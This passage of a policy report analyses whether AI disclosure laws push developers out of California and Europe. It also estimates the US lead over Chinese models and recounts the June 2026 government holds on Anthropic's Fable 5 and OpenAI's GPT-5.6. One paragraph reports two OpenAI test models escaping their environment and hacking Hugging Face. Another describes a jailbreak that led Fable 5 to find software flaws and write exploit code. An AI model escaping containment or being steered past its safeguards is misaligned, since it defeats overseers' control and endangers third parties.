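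Hiring data would be better evidence of whether a disclosure law drives developers away. A researcher could compare where covered developers advertise technical jobs with where AI companies that the law does not cover advertise theirs. Suppose the share of job advertisements in California fell from 60 percent to 50 percent at the covered developers and from 58 percent to 51 percent at the other companies. High rents or state taxes could explain a seven-point fall in both groups, leaving three points that the law might explain.

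The comparison should start before the law takes effect. Janßen and colleagues found that app developers launched fewer new products before the GDPR took effect, because they knew it was coming. For California, the comparison should start no later than September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and preferably a year or more earlier.

Even a careful comparison might not settle the question. With only two to eight covered companies, one company's unrelated decision, such as opening a large office in Seattle to be near a cloud provider, could look like an effect of the law. The law might also lead a company not to develop a system, and Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build* that outsiders can rarely see such decisions. They found six kinds of reason for these decisions, including legal concerns, cost, technical problems and changes in a company's priorities, so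 even a company's own staff might disagree about how much a disclosure law had mattered.

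## Exit threats by AI companies and what followed

Public threats to leave are easy to date, and anyone can check what the company did next, whereas a gradual shift of jobs or computers is hard to detect. Since 2023 the clearest cases have involved OpenAI, and few of them concerned disclosure. Companies have also kept particular products out of Europe, which is more common than leaving and costs them much less.

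### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

The first time OpenAI withdrew from a market, a regulator had left it little choice. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which later acted against DeepSeek, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using so much personal data to train its models, did not tell people how it used their information, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

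In April the Garante listed the changes that would let ChatGPT return. OpenAI published more information about its training data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data, and added an age check. The service came back on April 28, four weeks after the order.

OpenAI had not threatened anything, and the Garante did not drop its main demands. The company decided that access to a market of about 59 million people was worth adding a few notices and forms. The case differs from disclosure laws because the Italian order stopped the service, while a late report under SB 53 leads at most to a fine. But it is one of the few cases in which a government held firm and a leading developer had to choose between complying and staying out of the market.

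### Altman's remark about the EU

Less than a month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave the whole EU. After a panel discussion in London on May 24, 2023, he told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, which the EU was still drafting, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He added that there were "technical limits to what's possible".

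Altman was complaining about the draft's "high-risk" category, which carried additional safety requirements. Under the wording at the time, the EU might have put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that category, and OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system was not inherently high-risk. Altman did not object to regulation in general. Eight days earlier he had asked Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, a much heavier burden than disclosure.

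Thierry Breton, the EU industry commissioner, answered the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", Malay Mail reported. On May 26, two days after the threat, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

The EU also changed the rule. Altman had told Reuters that week that he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back". The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that tracks companies' safety policies, records that OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2023 to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Google DeepMind and Meta lobbied along similar lines, so it is impossible to say how much Altman's remark about leaving contributed to the change. The final Act, adopted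 in 2024, gave general-purpose models their own duties, with heavier ones for the largest, instead of treating them all as high-risk by default.

OpenAI therefore never had to choose between leaving and accepting the rules it disliked. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, and in late July 2026 it published an account of how its safety work matched the Code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). The rules for AI models became enforceable two days after Daws's article appeared (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

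### OpenAI's warning about SB 1047

OpenAI did not say it would leave California in its August 2024 letter against the state's SB 1047, though the letter is often remembered as a threat to do so. The company predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave, but called itself "a San Francisco-based company" and quoted Representative Lofgren's warning about what other companies might do.

The report that came closest to describing an actual withdrawal appeared at about the same time, in *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. It quoted one unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's property plans, who said the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over California's regulations. A company loses little by pausing such talks for a few weeks, and news of the pause could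 have helped OpenAI's lobbying whether or not the bill was the real reason.

Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) reports that OpenAI added 315,000 square feet in San Francisco's Mission Bay district in 2024, on top of 486,600 square feet it had sublet from Uber. The article does not give the month. If OpenAI signed the lease after the bill failed, the bill may have been holding it back, but if it signed before August, the pause concerned space beyond this lease.

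### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The risk of companies leaving is not among the reasons that Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave. He made three main objections:

- The bill covered models according to their cost and computing power, so the public might feel safe while smaller models became just as dangerous.
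- It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for something risky.
- It did not rest on enough evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

OpenAI spent most of its letter arguing that only the federal government should regulate these risks. Newsom also rejected this argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

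Competition may have influenced Newsom more than he admitted in his veto message. He opened it by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, the same count as in the Encina study, and he warned against curtailing innovation. Earlier in September he had told a conference that the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill*.

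Newsom's first objection, to the threshold, is also hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, and it adds a revenue test, so it leaves out even more small developers than SB 1047 did. The bigger differences between the bills are in provisions the industry had fought over, such as liability and the shutdown requirement. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds, or the threshold may never have been the deciding issue. Because he vetoed SB 1047, nobody found out whether engineers would have left under it.

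### OpenAI's restructuring and its promise to stay

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state put up obstacles to the company's restructuring. The dispute was about the company's structure rather than disclosure. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to convert its commercial arm into a new kind of for-profit company, and $19 billion in funding depended on the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* explains that foundations, nonprofits and labour unions wanted the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to make sure the plan complied with charity law. OpenAI denied having any plans to leave.

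The next month, Altman reportedly told Bonta in a call that OpenAI wanted to stay in California and would neither leave nor sue if he blocked the restructuring. But the company had also spent months describing itself as central to the state's economy. The Journal took this as a hint about the jobs and capital California could lose, according to a summary by Asianet Newsable.

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), who undertook not to object to the restructuring. The preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state. OpenAI agreed to these terms, among others:

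- It will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California, subject to its directors' duties under Delaware law.
- It will give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before moving either headquarters out of the state.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit will keep its authority to halt the release of a model, and the attorney general will get advance notice of any material change to that authority.
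- Senior managers will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

In some respects this is closer supervision than SB 53 provides, since that law doesn't require regular meetings or specify who inside a company can stop a release. OpenAI accepted this supervision because the restructuring was worth billions of dollars. A company that accepts this much oversight to get a deal it wants is unlikely to leave over a quarterly summary of risks.

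OpenAI's promise to stay covers only its headquarters, the easiest part of a company to move, and not where it trains its models or employs its researchers. OpenAI could also leave after 21 days' notice if its directors decided that their duties required it. Still, the state cared enough about keeping the company to list its location first among the terms. OpenAI's size gave it bargaining power without an open threat, and that power could have just as much influence on a legislature considering a disclosure bill.

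### After SB 53

Before SB 53 passed, Anthropic endorsed it and TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed it, according to the Future of Life Institute. TechNet argued that the bill was too broad and that the reports it required could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The institute lists no public position for Meta, xAI or OpenAI.

OpenAI's position was less neutral than that entry suggests. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international safety frameworks, including the EU Code (Lehane, 2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against SB 53. Both accounts can be right, since a company can lobby against a bill without publicly opposing it by name.

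Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes a law that industry lobbying had weakened, with legislators having dropped provisions on safety and liability from it. The companies therefore faced a milder version than the one they had objected to.

These companies do not appear to have started leaving California. Google and Meta still have their headquarters in Silicon Valley, and Meta called the signed law a positive step. xAI sued California at the end of 2025 over a different law, which requires developers to describe their training data, and later sued Colorado. A lawsuit costs far less than a relocation and, if it succeeds, removes the rule for good.

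OpenAI initially resisted SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. In July 2026, two models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, since it did not meet SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident. In August, the company asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, it also called for binding national rules (Euronews 2026, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*).

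These would be duties on development itself, the kind that Andreessen Horowitz had thought most likely to drive companies away. They are also expensive. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused some internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, until stronger controls were ready. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could build a regulatory "moat" around large companies because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them. He added that the protections might still be necessary. If Kimura is right about the moat, large developers can have a reason to stay and support a costly rule, while smaller ones have more reason to complain.

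In October, Anthropic also asked Newsom for a stronger law that would let the state ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two years earlier, Anthropic had worried about letting the attorney general seek court orders under SB 1047 before any harm had occurred.

### New York, Illinois and a federal ban

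Warnings about New York's RAISE Act came mostly from organizations that represent developers. The Future of Life Institute lists three Meta-affiliated groups that opposed it: Tech:NYC, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and the AI Alliance, which had predicted that developers would leave. A trade group's prediction is hard to check because the group has no laboratory to move and does not commit its members to moving theirs.

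No large developer appears to have announced that it would leave a state because of SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and companies may make such threats to legislators in private.

Proposals in Congress would give companies a much stronger reason to go abroad. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that on September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A developer whose main goal is to build such a system could not pursue it under the ban. But the bill has not become law, so no company has had to decide whether to leave. When the bill was presented, technology executives were themselves urging the United Nations to act.

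### Two headquarters that did leave

Two well-known technology companies, both belonging to Elon Musk, did leave California. In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas. He called the final straw a new state law that stops schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity. Musk said he had warned Newsom about a year earlier that laws of this kind would drive companies away.

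Musk carried out this threat, although other motives probably contributed. He had already moved to Texas himself, and SpaceX had spent years building a launch site there. X moved its headquarters to Texas, but many of its engineers stayed in the Bay Area. When it closed its San Francisco office, it sent many of the employees to San Jose and Palo Alto, where some of them shared space with xAI.

A month after announcing these departures, Musk publicly supported SB 1047, the strictest AI bill California's legislature has passed, so his objection to the state's laws evidently did not extend to AI safety rules. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which gave xAI a parent company in Texas, but Musk said the merger was for his plans to put data centres in orbit.

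### Products that reached Europe late

Partial exits are much better documented than full ones. The table lists some of the best-known delays, drawing on the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Fortune (2025), and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI chatbot | Arrived 18 months after the US launch | Data protection law |
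| Google's AI Overviews | Arrived nine months late, at first in eight member states | Regulation in general |
| Apple Intelligence | Arrived about five months late | Competition law |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Arrived about a month late | Press reports suggested the AI Act's limits on inferring emotions |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Arrived less than three months late | Uncertainty about regulation |
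| Meta's Llama 4 models | Left out of the launch in April 2025 | Regulation in general |

Only the voice mode has an apparent link to the AI Act, and the link is weak. The Act bans inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, so Taylor Wessing found the connection ambiguous. OpenAI released the feature in the EU without waiting for the law to change.

The best evidence is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which studied 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each American release with what happened in Europe, then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of any delay. They found that companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU (roughly 41) and 7 percent in the UK (roughly 26). Of the 68 cases they identified across both markets, they tentatively attributed 56 to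 regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

The regulation in question was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Press coverage, including *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), presented this as the main finding. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused a delay. That is reassuring about disclosure rules, but the evidence is thin because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring them.

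Another weakness of the attributions is that researchers who rely on public statements often have to accept a company's own explanation for a delay. A company that holds back a product because it is short of chips may prefer to blame a regulator, so the true share of delays caused by regulation could be lower than 56 in 68.

Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. Few of the delays affected the top-ranked model at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was ranked the most capable model in the world, although developers there could use it through the API from the first day. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

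The two markets have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. If so, a disclosure rule that states exactly what to file and when should cause less delay than a vague one, even if it requires more information.

Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies held a publicly released model back from the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies now have experienced compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators have clarified the rules. It concludes that American national security policy may now do more than regulation to keep frontier models out of Europe, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

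### Meta and the EU Code of Practice

Meta also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025).

Meta refused to sign the Code in protest but did not leave Europe. Signing is voluntary, and the Act binds Meta either way. By refusing, Meta gave up the easiest way to show that it complies, but it kept its European users and took on no obligation to leave anything out.

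Most of its American competitors signed. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

xAI's choice is informative because the chapter it accepted is the one most like the American disclosure laws. The chapters xAI declined deal with technical documentation and with copyright in training data, and it sued California over the same sort of information. For at least one frontier developer, then, describing how it trained a model seems to be a bigger worry than describing the model's dangers.

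### The record in one place

| Episode | Rule at issue | What became of the rule | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection order | Regulator kept its main demands | Left for four weeks, then complied |
| Altman on the EU, 2023 | High-risk category in the draft AI Act | EU gave general-purpose models separate duties | Stayed and signed the Code |
| OpenAI on SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties and liability | Newsom vetoed the bill | Reportedly paused office talks; expanded in San Francisco the same year |
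| Musk's companies, 2024 | Law on schools and gender identity | Took effect | Moved two headquarters to Texas |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Charity law | Attorney general accepted the plan on conditions | Promised to keep its headquarters in California |
| SB 53, 2025 | Disclosure | Legislature softened the bill, then passed it | No announced departures; OpenAI and Anthropic asked for more |
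| Late products in the EU, mostly 2023 to 2025 | Mostly data protection law | Stayed in force, with clearer guidance | Delayed or withheld about one model release in nine |
| Meta and the EU Code, 2025 | Voluntary Code of Practice | Took effect unchanged | Refused to sign but stayed in the market |

No company in the table moved its AI development because of an AI law. This is weak evidence that the companies were bluffing, because governments seldom made them choose between complying and leaving. The EU rewrote the rules that Altman had complained about, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and California softened SB 53 before passing it.

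This selection problem can hide many serious threats. Suppose companies make 20 threats to leave, eight serious and 12 bluffs. Legislators can partly tell them apart, so they soften the rule in seven of the serious cases and five of the bluffs. The other eight rules take effect unchanged, and only one of the companies involved meant to leave. A later count would find one departure in 20 threats, or 5 percent, although 40 percent of the threats were serious. These figures are invented, but the bias would appear whenever legislators are more likely to give way to a threat they believe.

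The same record could exist if every threat was a bluff and legislators gave way for other reasons. It therefore doesn't show whether developers would have left under SB 1047.

Rules stayed in force in only a few cases, and the results were mixed. OpenAI returned to Italy within a month, on the regulator's terms. Europe's data protection law caused delays, most of which ended. Musk's companies made the move he had warned about, but over a law unrelated to AI, and many of X's engineers stayed in the region. Companies that reacted to a rule usually held something back temporarily or moved something that was easy to move, as evidence from other industries would predict.

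The selection problem matters less for disclosure laws than for stricter ones. Judging whether SB 53 will drive developers away requires knowing how they behave under the softened law that California passed, not under the drafts that failed. That law has been in force for eleven months, and two of the companies it most clearly affects have asked the state to strengthen it. Eleven months is too short to show where companies will put their next laboratories, but a company that found the law intolerable would have had time to announce that it was leaving.

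The record does not show that developers would also stay under approval rules, because no American state has ever made a frontier developer wait for permission to release a model. The federal government came close once, in June 2026, but it used export controls, which would still have applied if the company had moved to another state.

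## What a delayed release costs against Chinese competitors

How much a delayed release hurts American developers against Chinese competitors depends on how far ahead the Americans are and whether delaying one model also delays the next. The two holds of June 2026, one on Anthropic's newest models and one on OpenAI's, are the closest thing to a test, because each kept a leading American model from the public while Chinese developers continued releasing theirs.

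### How far ahead the best American models are

The best-documented estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from CAISI (2026), the federal testing centre. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then treated AI models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

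*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted the test results, giving the five subjects equal weight. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of solving it. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The American model with the score closest to DeepSeek V4's was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

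American models gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or about 58 a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 was 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of American progress, so a 14-day delay would be too small for CAISI's method to detect.

DeepSeek estimated a smaller gap in its technical paper, putting V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. The Council thought the gap might be widening as American companies use AI to build their next models. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and DeepSeek could not have trained on two of them.

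Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. That calculation predates the latest Chinese releases. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been only four months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so the Chinese lag has probably shrunk.

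The gap between American and Chinese models seemed to shrink again on July 16, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimated the gap at roughly half the usual figure.

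Government testers found a much wider gap in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

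By autumn most estimates of the American lead were back at six months or more. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* compared Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro with the first American model to beat its score on Epoch's index. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, gave an estimate at a Harvard forum covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang, a writer on China, gave a slightly longer one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

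| Source | Date | Basis | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations | April 2026 | DeepSeek's own tests of V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to before Kimi K3 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Lambert, Interconnects | July 2026 | Judgment after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |
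| Sullivan, The Harvard Crimson | October 2026 | Judgment | About 6 months |
| Reply to Abu Baker | November 2026 | Epoch's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6 months |
| Wang, Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Judgment | 6 to 9 months |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. Stanford's AI Index had put it at 2.7 percent in March, Futurism reports, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, had put it at around 3 percent in October. These figures come from different tests and can't be converted into months, so a gap of 3 percent and a gap of eight months can describe the same two models. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 by three percentage points on one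 set of competition mathematics problems and by 39 points on hacking challenges.

### How much of the lead a wait uses up

Six months, or about 183 days, is a reasonable middle estimate of the lead over Chinese competitors in late 2026. In May, some in the industry asked for a 14-day review period. A wait of that length would use up about 8 percent of a six-month lead, 12 percent of a four-month lead, or 6 percent of an eight-month lead.

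But developers release many models, so it matters whether the delays accumulate. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 60 days, and officials hold each one for 14 days.

If the researchers start the next model while officials examine the current one, the developer releases its first six models on days 14, 74, 134, 194, 254 and 314. Each is 14 days late, and the delay does not grow with later models.

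If the researchers cannot start the next model until the current one is out, each wait delays every later model. The sixth model comes out on day 384 instead of day 300, so the developer loses 84 days, or 46 percent of the lead.

A real wait may postpone the next model by only part of its length. If *w* is the wait in days, *n* the number of releases and *s* the share of each wait that carries over to the next model, then:

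*days lost = w + (n − 1) × s × w*

If a developer waits 14 days before each of six releases, and a quarter of each wait carries over to later releases, it loses 31.5 days, or 17 percent of its lead.

How much of a delay carries over to the next model depends on how much staff time and computing power the wait diverts from it. Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyberattacks. If an official review requires a similar effort, and some of those staff would otherwise have been training the next model, some of the delay carries over. Lost sales can also delay the next model if they leave the company less money for computing power.

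The American lead depends on the best model that any American developer has released, so if OpenAI waits while Anthropic sells an equally good model, the lead does not change. Delays at different companies therefore do not add up. Neil Chilson's observation that developers had released six models in three months is a good reason to worry about reviewers' workload, but it does not mean that a 14-day review of each would have set the country back 84 days.

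The loss is also smaller if Chinese developers depend on American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that these developers get part of their ability from American sources. The main example is distillation, or training on a better model's outputs. Nobody knows how much of a Chinese developer's progress comes from copying the newest American model, but if it were 30 percent, a 14-day wait would also delay that developer by about four days, and the American lead would shrink by about ten days instead of 14.

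Percentages like these give every day of the lead equal weight. People who expect AI to speed up its own development put more weight on the final weeks, but their argument is mainly about the models developers have, whether or not they are released, and nearly all estimates of the lead compare released models.

### Notices, test periods and approvals

A duty to give notice, such as California's report on release day, normally adds no wait. The EU's two-week period for telling the Commission about a large model is a deadline for sending the notice, not a waiting period, and the developer can keep training in the meantime.

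A test period with a fixed limit causes a one-time loss. It may delay the launch by less than its full length, because developers already spend weeks on their own tests and safeguards between finishing a model and launching it. If officials need 30 days and the company would have spent 20 on its own work anyway, the launch is delayed by 10 days.

If an approval law sets a deadline for the decision and officials look only at the finished model, approval delays a company as much as a test of that length would. Delays start to accumulate from one model to the next if officials demand changes that occupy the research staff, or if the company also needs permission to use the model internally, since it may want that model to help build the next one.

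| Rule | Delay to each launch | Does it delay the next model? | Lost after six releases | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report due at launch | None | No | 0 days | 0% |
| 30-day test, 20 days of it during the company's own preparation | 10 days | No | 10 days | 5% |
| 14-day test after the company's preparation | 14 days | No | 14 days | 8% |
| 30-day test after the company's preparation | 30 days | No | 30 days | 16% |
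| 14-day approval that holds up the next model | 14 days | Yes | 84 days | 46% |
| 30-day approval that holds up the next model | 30 days | Yes | 180 days | 98% |

In the last case, the lead disappears after six releases if Chinese developers keep their pace. The objection that rules would help China is therefore strong against an approval rule that also delays development, but weak against a rule that requires a report at launch.

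### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

The government's order arrived three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

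Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had found. The jailbreak made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

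That is the company's own account, and it had a strong incentive to play down the danger. But if the account is right, the order took a model off the market for something customers could still do with a Chinese one.

Anthropic then worked with officials to train a better classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the new one stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding work. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

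Eighteen days is about 10 percent of a six-month lead. This overstates the damage in one respect, because Fable 5 was already finished and the delay need not make its successors late. When it came back, its lead over Chinese models had shrunk only by whatever they had gained in those 18 days.

The order was also worse than a delayed launch because it restricted use within the company. A company that holds back a release can still use the model itself, but this order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company suspended access for all users. If its engineers relied on Mythos or Fable to build the next model, that model was also set back by part of the 18 days. No disclosure rule restricts internal use in this way.

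Some of the harm may also outlast the outage. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and thinks companies now have to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's hold was milder. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month, including at White House meetings that Sam Altman attended in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On June 26 it released the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release and that it expected a general release within weeks. It also said this kind of process kept the best tools from the people who needed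 them.

During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that everyone would get the model on July 9.

Officials and journalists described the end of the hold differently. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* treated it as an approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called it a green light, but quoted a White House official who said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official was formally right, since Trump's June order rules out compulsory licensing. But OpenAI had said that a staggered release was not its preference, and the request was hard to refuse because the government had shut down the best model of OpenAI's main competitor two weeks earlier.

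The hold lasted 13 days, about 7 percent of a six-month lead, and it happened despite a month of briefings. Testing a model early saves time only if the officials who see it have a deadline, and these officials had none.

For five days, from June 26 until Fable 5 came back on July 1, the newest models from both companies were off general sale. The best models most people could buy from either company were those that had led the market before June, such as GPT-5.5.

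### Discretion and disclosure

No document required by a disclosure law led to either hold. OpenAI shared GPT-5.6 voluntarily, and SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the jailbreak, which falls outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The order against Anthropic also came after the release, when a pre-release report would already have been filed.

In both cases, officials acted at their own discretion. The government had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it would act, and it set no date for a decision. Anthropic complained that applying the same test to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Like Amodei in his June essay, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

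It has also started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much an attacker gains compared with existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low, since weaker models could do the same thing. A standard like this, with a deadline, would make an open-ended hold more like the 14-day or 30-day tests in the table.

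OpenAI's case somewhat supports the fear that early disclosure invites demands, since the government asked for a restricted launch during the month of briefings. The three state laws give officials fewer chances to make such demands, because the required reports go to state offices that cannot stop a release.

### What Chinese developers and their customers did

Chinese companies released two strong models around the time of the holds. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which an AI does programming work over many steps on its own. ChinaTechNews links the model to the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's gap from 9 to 6 percent in June. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 a week after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, then posted Kimi K3's weights on July 27.

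The American holds can't have prompted the development of either model. A frontier training run can take months, so both companies must have been well into development before June 12. At most, the holds gave the Chinese launches a better reception. The gap would also have looked narrower in June if Bloomberg's analysts left out an American model that nobody could use, though ChinaTechNews does not say whether they did.

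Customers using Fable 5 were the most likely to switch, but two things made them less likely to choose a Chinese model. They had been able to buy Fable for only three days, so few can have built products around it, and the easiest replacement was Opus 4.8, from the same company, which stayed online throughout.

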